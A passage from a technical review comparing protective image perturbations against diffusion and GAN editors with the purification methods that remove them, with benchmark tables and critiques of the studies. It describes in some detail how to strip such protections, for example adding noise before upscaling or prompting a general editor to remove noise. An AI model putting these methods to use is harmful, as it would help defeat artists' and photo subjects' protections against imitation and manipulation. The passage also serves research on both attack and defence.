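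Both methods defeated blurs of various types and strengths, with fairly similar success rates. Cycling did better against strong Gaussian blur, and averaging did better against box blur, which weights all the neighbouring pixels equally. Cycling is the better choice for most attackers because it takes less computation.

These tests used fixed filters, and no model user chose a new filter after seeing the perturbation. Broad patterns that survive ten blurs will probably survive another, but that is little evidence that they would survive a cleaning method that works differently.

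### Detecting and repairing perturbed faces

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *MagDR*, take the side of someone running a face-manipulation network on protected photographs. Their system first judges from the network's output whether the photograph carries a perturbation, then tries to repair the photograph. It has two detectors:

- The distortion detector divides the face into regions and compares how much the network changed each one. If the user asked for different hair and the mouth changed more than the hair, the photograph is suspect.
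- The consistency detector filters the photograph in several ways and runs the network on each version. Perturbations are fragile, so the outputs for a perturbed photograph vary more than those for a clean one.

The table shows how well they detected PGD perturbations on three tasks, using CycleGAN, StarGAN and GANimation. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of perturbed pictures detected, and a perfect score is 1.

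| Detector | Face replacement | Face editing | Facial reenactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method for each task | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Distortion only | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Consistency only | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The distortion detector works best when the damage is confined to part of the face, and the consistency detector works best when the damage covers the whole image.

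To repair an image, MagDR chooses a sequence of ordinary image filters for each region of the face, keeping those that lower the detectors' combined score. The network's outputs for the repaired and original photographs had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.88. An existing defence that enlarges the picture with a super-resolution network reached 0.86, and JPEG compression alone reached 0.82, so MagDR's filter selection adds little. Two defences that randomly alter the picture scored below 0.1. The comparison has no result for unrepaired perturbed photographs, so it is hard to tell how much damage there was to undo.

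Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, but only against the detectors. Every detector's F1 score fell as the attack ran longer, and MagDR's fell the least. The researchers would ideally make the repair step non-differentiable so that an attacker can't backpropagate through it. This is weak protection, because an attacker can estimate the gradient from queries or replace the step with a smooth approximation.

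They point out that image-translation networks are easier to defend than classifiers because attacks usually leave meaningless patterns in the output, and they expect future attacks to produce more natural results. Their CycleGAN attack already aimed to return the original photograph, which might count as a more natural result. Detection still reached 0.97 in the face-replacement column, which seems to report this attack.

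### Moving a picture back towards the likely ones

A blur relies on a crude assumption about photographs, namely that fine detail matters less than broad shapes. A generative model contains much richer information about what photographs look like. Kim and colleagues describe the ideal cleaner as one that receives the protected picture x̂ and returns

the y that maximises log p(y), subject to ‖y − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε,

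where p(y) is the probability of y among natural pictures. The clean original is always one of the candidates, because it differs from x̂ by at most ε. If the perturbation has made the picture less likely, the cleaner can therefore always find something better.

The cleaner might not return the original, though, because another candidate, perhaps a slightly smoother one, may be even more likely. This hardly matters to a user who only wants a picture that the model can edit properly, but it may matter to someone copying an artist's brushwork.

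No one can compute this maximum exactly for real photographs. DiffPure, originally a defence for classifiers, approximates it by adding noise to the picture and running a diffusion model to remove it. The noise doesn't erase the perturbation. If every value in a 512 by 512 colour picture has moved by 16/255 and the picture is mixed equally with noise, the clean and perturbed versions still differ by about 111 standard deviations of the noise along the direction of δ. Someone who had both versions could easily tell which one the noise had been added to. The diffusion model receives only the noisy picture and fills in what pictures usually contain, which leaves out most perturbations. More noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of what makes the face or painting recognisable.

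GrIDPure extends DiffPure to larger pictures by cleaning overlapping tiles and merging them. PDM-Pure, from Xue and Chen, cleans the picture with a pixel-space diffusion model, the kind they found hard to attack. The perturbation makes a diffusion model reconstruct protected pictures badly, so IMPRESS adjusts the picture until the model can reconstruct it, while keeping it similar in appearance to the protected version.

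Kim and colleagues compared these methods on 80 photographs edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the FID between edits of the protected pictures and edits of the originals, so a higher number means more protection remains.

| Cleaner | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | Mist | SDS | BlurGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 256 | 234 | 189 | 116 |
| JPEG | 141 | 217 | 161 | 134 | 108 |
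| JPEG, then upscaling | 105 | 130 | 124 | 91 | 116 |
| Noise, then upscaling | 104 | 109 | 101 | 97 | 120 |
| DiffPure | 92 | 98 | 91 | 97 | 119 |
| GrIDPure | 128 | 124 | 140 | 115 | 133 |
| PDM-Pure | 124 | 109 | 122 | 107 | 149 |
| IMPRESS | 173 | 198 | 209 | 156 | 114 |

IMPRESS weakened the four older protections the least, leaving 77 to 90% of the original score. DiffPure left 38 to 51%, and GrIDPure, a more complex extension of it, was less effective. JPEG compression alone was fairly weak but became much more effective when followed by upscaling.

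Cleaning also changes the picture, so edits would differ somewhat even without a perturbation. Kim and colleagues give no scores for unperturbed pictures put through the same cleaners. In another of their tests, a perturbation with a quarter of the budget scored only 29 after cleaning, so at least one cleaner adds little to the score by itself. But some of the 90 to 100 points left after DiffPure could come from DiffPure itself, in which case it removes more of the protection than the table suggests.

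### Upscalers and the protection of artists

Hönig and colleagues, who studied whether perturbations can protect artists from imitation, introduced the combination of noise and upscaling. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues explain in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026) why both parts are needed. The upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures, removes no perturbation on its own. But its developers trained it on noisy pictures, so adding noise first gives it the kind of picture it has learned to clean. According to Kim and colleagues, Hönig and colleagues claim that this works without reducing image quality.

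Automatic scores don't help much in judging how well cleaning works on art. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by textual inversion on the work of five artists chosen from the Hönig study. Noise and upscaling lowered the FID of the four older protections from 196–233 to 177–194, a much smaller drop than in the editing test. FID would stay high even if cleaning worked perfectly, because two sets of newly generated paintings differ from each other anyway, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean the protections resisted cleaning. FID also doesn't measure whether the artist's style is recognisable. Hönig and colleagues evaluated their method with a user study, which suits the question better.

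### Cleaning with a general-purpose editor

Pleimling and colleagues used existing image editors to clean protected pictures, giving them a short instruction to remove noise. The editors included Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator.

In one test, Pleimling and colleagues cleaned photographs protected by UnGANable, which adds a perturbation to photographs of faces to protect them from GAN-based editors. Such an editor first searches for the latent code that reproduces the face, and the perturbation leads the search to the wrong code. The test included only photographs that UnGANable had protected successfully, so without cleaning none of the reconstructions matched the right person. After cleaning with Stable Diffusion 3, 77.8% matched, compared with 48.3% for DiffPure. Gaussian smoothing reached 63.3%, the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so only the newer models clearly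 improved on an ordinary filter.

The 77.8% figure also depends on picking the best of eight instructions after seeing the results. Pleimling and colleagues report that the rate ranged from 63 to 78% across these instructions and averaged 69%. A model user can usually check the output and try again, so the best result can be a reasonable guide, but it overstates what one attempt achieves.

They also cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with DreamBooth. A CLIP classifier included Van Gogh in its top three predictions for 1.3% of the pictures generated after fine-tuning on the protected paintings, and for 74.6% when the paintings were first cleaned with FLUX. INSIGHT, a specialised method that uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide, reached 48.2%. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the top prediction for only 4.1% of the pictures.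 There is no figure for unprotected paintings to show how high the scores could go.

Cleaning the Mist-protected paintings with FLUX made them less similar to the originals. Their SSIM with the originals fell from 0.81 to 0.43. FLUX therefore produced different pictures that a model could learn from, rather than recovering the originals, as expected from the argument about likely pictures.

### Training a cleaner for one protection

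LightShed trains an autoencoder to estimate the perturbation that a protection tool adds, then subtracts the estimate from the protected picture. Since many protection tools are public, the model user can create training pairs by applying one to clean pictures. In principle this is a serious threat to any public tool, because the autoencoder learns the patterns of that tool's perturbations instead of relying on general knowledge of photographs.

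Pleimling and colleagues compared LightShed with FLUX, GPT-4o, and noise plus upscaling on cat photographs protected with Mist. They used textual inversion to learn the subject from each set of photographs, then showed people pairs of the generated pictures. In one study, each pair included a picture from a model trained on clean photographs. The 15 participants preferred that picture to LightShed's in over 85% of pairs, both for image quality and for how well it showed a cat.

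Pleimling and colleagues' study is a poor test of their conclusion that LightShed fails to remove Mist. Participants showed no statistically significant preference for pictures made from unprotected photographs over those made from protected, uncleaned ones. Either Mist did little damage in this setting, or the study was too small to detect it, with only 100 pairs spread over five conditions. LightShed's pictures may have looked bad because of flaws that LightShed itself introduced. The study was also run by the developers of a rival method, though they used the trained model that LightShed's developers had supplied.

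GPT-4o's results were more striking. When judging how well a picture showed a cat, people preferred GPT-4o's pictures to the clean originals in more than 80% of pairs. In a second study, six participants preferred GPT-4o's pictures to those from LightShed and from noise and upscaling in 87 to 100% of pairs. Since its pictures were preferred even to the clean originals, GPT-4o is evidently improving the photograph as well as removing the perturbation. The same improvement could erase an artist's style, which this test can't detect.

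### Perturbations built to survive cleaning

BlurGuard puts the perturbation into patterns that cleaners are less likely to remove. Kim and colleagues divide the picture into regions with an automatic segmentation tool and blur the perturbation by a different amount in each:

x̂ = x + Σ Mᵣ · Blur(δ, σᵣ),

where Mᵣ selects region r and σᵣ sets its blur. A region with a lot of texture can hide finer patterns than a clear sky can.

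The method first chooses the blurs, using random noise in place of δ, to minimise the largest gap in log power between the clean and perturbed pictures across all frequency bands. It then fixes the blurs and runs 100 steps of PGD from δ = 0 on PhotoGuard's encoder loss, with the same frequency gap as a penalty. The random noise is therefore used only to choose the blurs. Each PGD step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign, because the blur already changes the gradient's direction and taking signs would distort it further.

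Kim and colleagues emphasise that BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its FID after the most effective cleaner, while the older methods kept 38 to 48%. But BlurGuard's FID before cleaning was only 116, against 189 to 256 for the older methods (see the table of cleaners), so any of them would do more damage if nobody cleaned the image. BlurGuard's lowest FID after cleaning was 108, about 10% higher than AdvDM's 98.

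BlurGuard's advantage was larger when the model user redrew the area around a face (163 against 134 for the best alternative). Mist beat it on textual inversion (194 against 182). In the main editing test, BlurGuard's changes to the image were less visible than those of the older methods, with an LPIPS of 0.21 against 0.30 to 0.36. BlurGuard could use a larger budget at equal visibility, so the comparison at 16/255 may understate its strength.

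Kim and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that a perturbation survives cleaning if it looks natural to the cleaner. When they removed the frequency penalty from the second stage, the score after cleaning rose from 108 to 114, even though the perturbation became more visible and its frequencies less natural. The broad patterns seem to provide most of the resistance to cleaning, while the penalty mainly makes them harder to see.

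Some cleaners can also remove low-frequency changes. Pleimling and colleagues tested VINE, a watermark that uses low frequencies to survive editing. FLUX left 88% of the watermarks detectable, but many of VINE's changes were near the picture's borders, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture left only 7% detectable.

An owner can also attack the purifier itself. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, also from 2025, runs its PGD attack only at timesteps where the picture has little noise. A purifier must pass through these timesteps to reach a clean picture, so errors there can survive into its output. The owner could also treat the purifier as one more transformation and average the gradient over its random noise, but each gradient would then have to pass through many denoising steps. In either case, the protection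 depends on how closely the model user's purifier resembles the one the owner attacked.

Pleimling and colleagues tried something similar with UnGANable. After each step of the attack, they cleaned the picture with Stable Diffusion XL and continued from the result. They used 17 photographs from which their cleaner had previously removed the protection, and it removed the protection again from 83% of them. The attack's loss stopped improving after four steps. They conclude that resistant perturbations are hard to make, but this test is not strong evidence because, as they describe it, the cleaner undid part of the progress after every step, and the attack did not backpropagate through the cleaner to find patterns that would survive.

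None of these tests used a cleaner that adapts to the new perturbation. Kim and colleagues took the best result from seven existing cleaners for each picture, which is stricter than using only one. However, all seven came before BlurGuard. A harder test would be to train a cleaner like LightShed on pairs made with BlurGuard, whose code is public.

### The owner has to move first

Cleaning has a poor record as a defence for classifiers because attackers could study each new cleaner and find a way round it. With protective perturbations, the owner acts first by publishing a picture with a fixed perturbation. The model user can save the picture and try again when a better cleaner appears. Kim and colleagues point out that the perturbation cannot be adapted to later cleaners. An improved protection tool helps only with new pictures.

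The model user can also try several cleaners and keep the best result, much as an attacker does with restarts. If each of seven cleaners worked on 30% of pictures independently, at least one would work on 92% of them. Real cleaners tend to succeed on the same pictures, so the gain is smaller, but the picture's owner still needs a perturbation that survives every cleaner the user tries.

A saboteur doesn't have this problem, because the attack only has to work once, against the filters in use that day. Unfortunately, cleaning therefore works much better against owners, who usually have the more legitimate aim, than against saboteurs.

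How much the delay matters depends on what the owner wants to prevent. A perturbation that defeats the cleaners available now could be enough to prevent a forged news photograph, which may be useless to the forger after a week. It may not be enough to protect an artist's style, which people may want to copy for decades.
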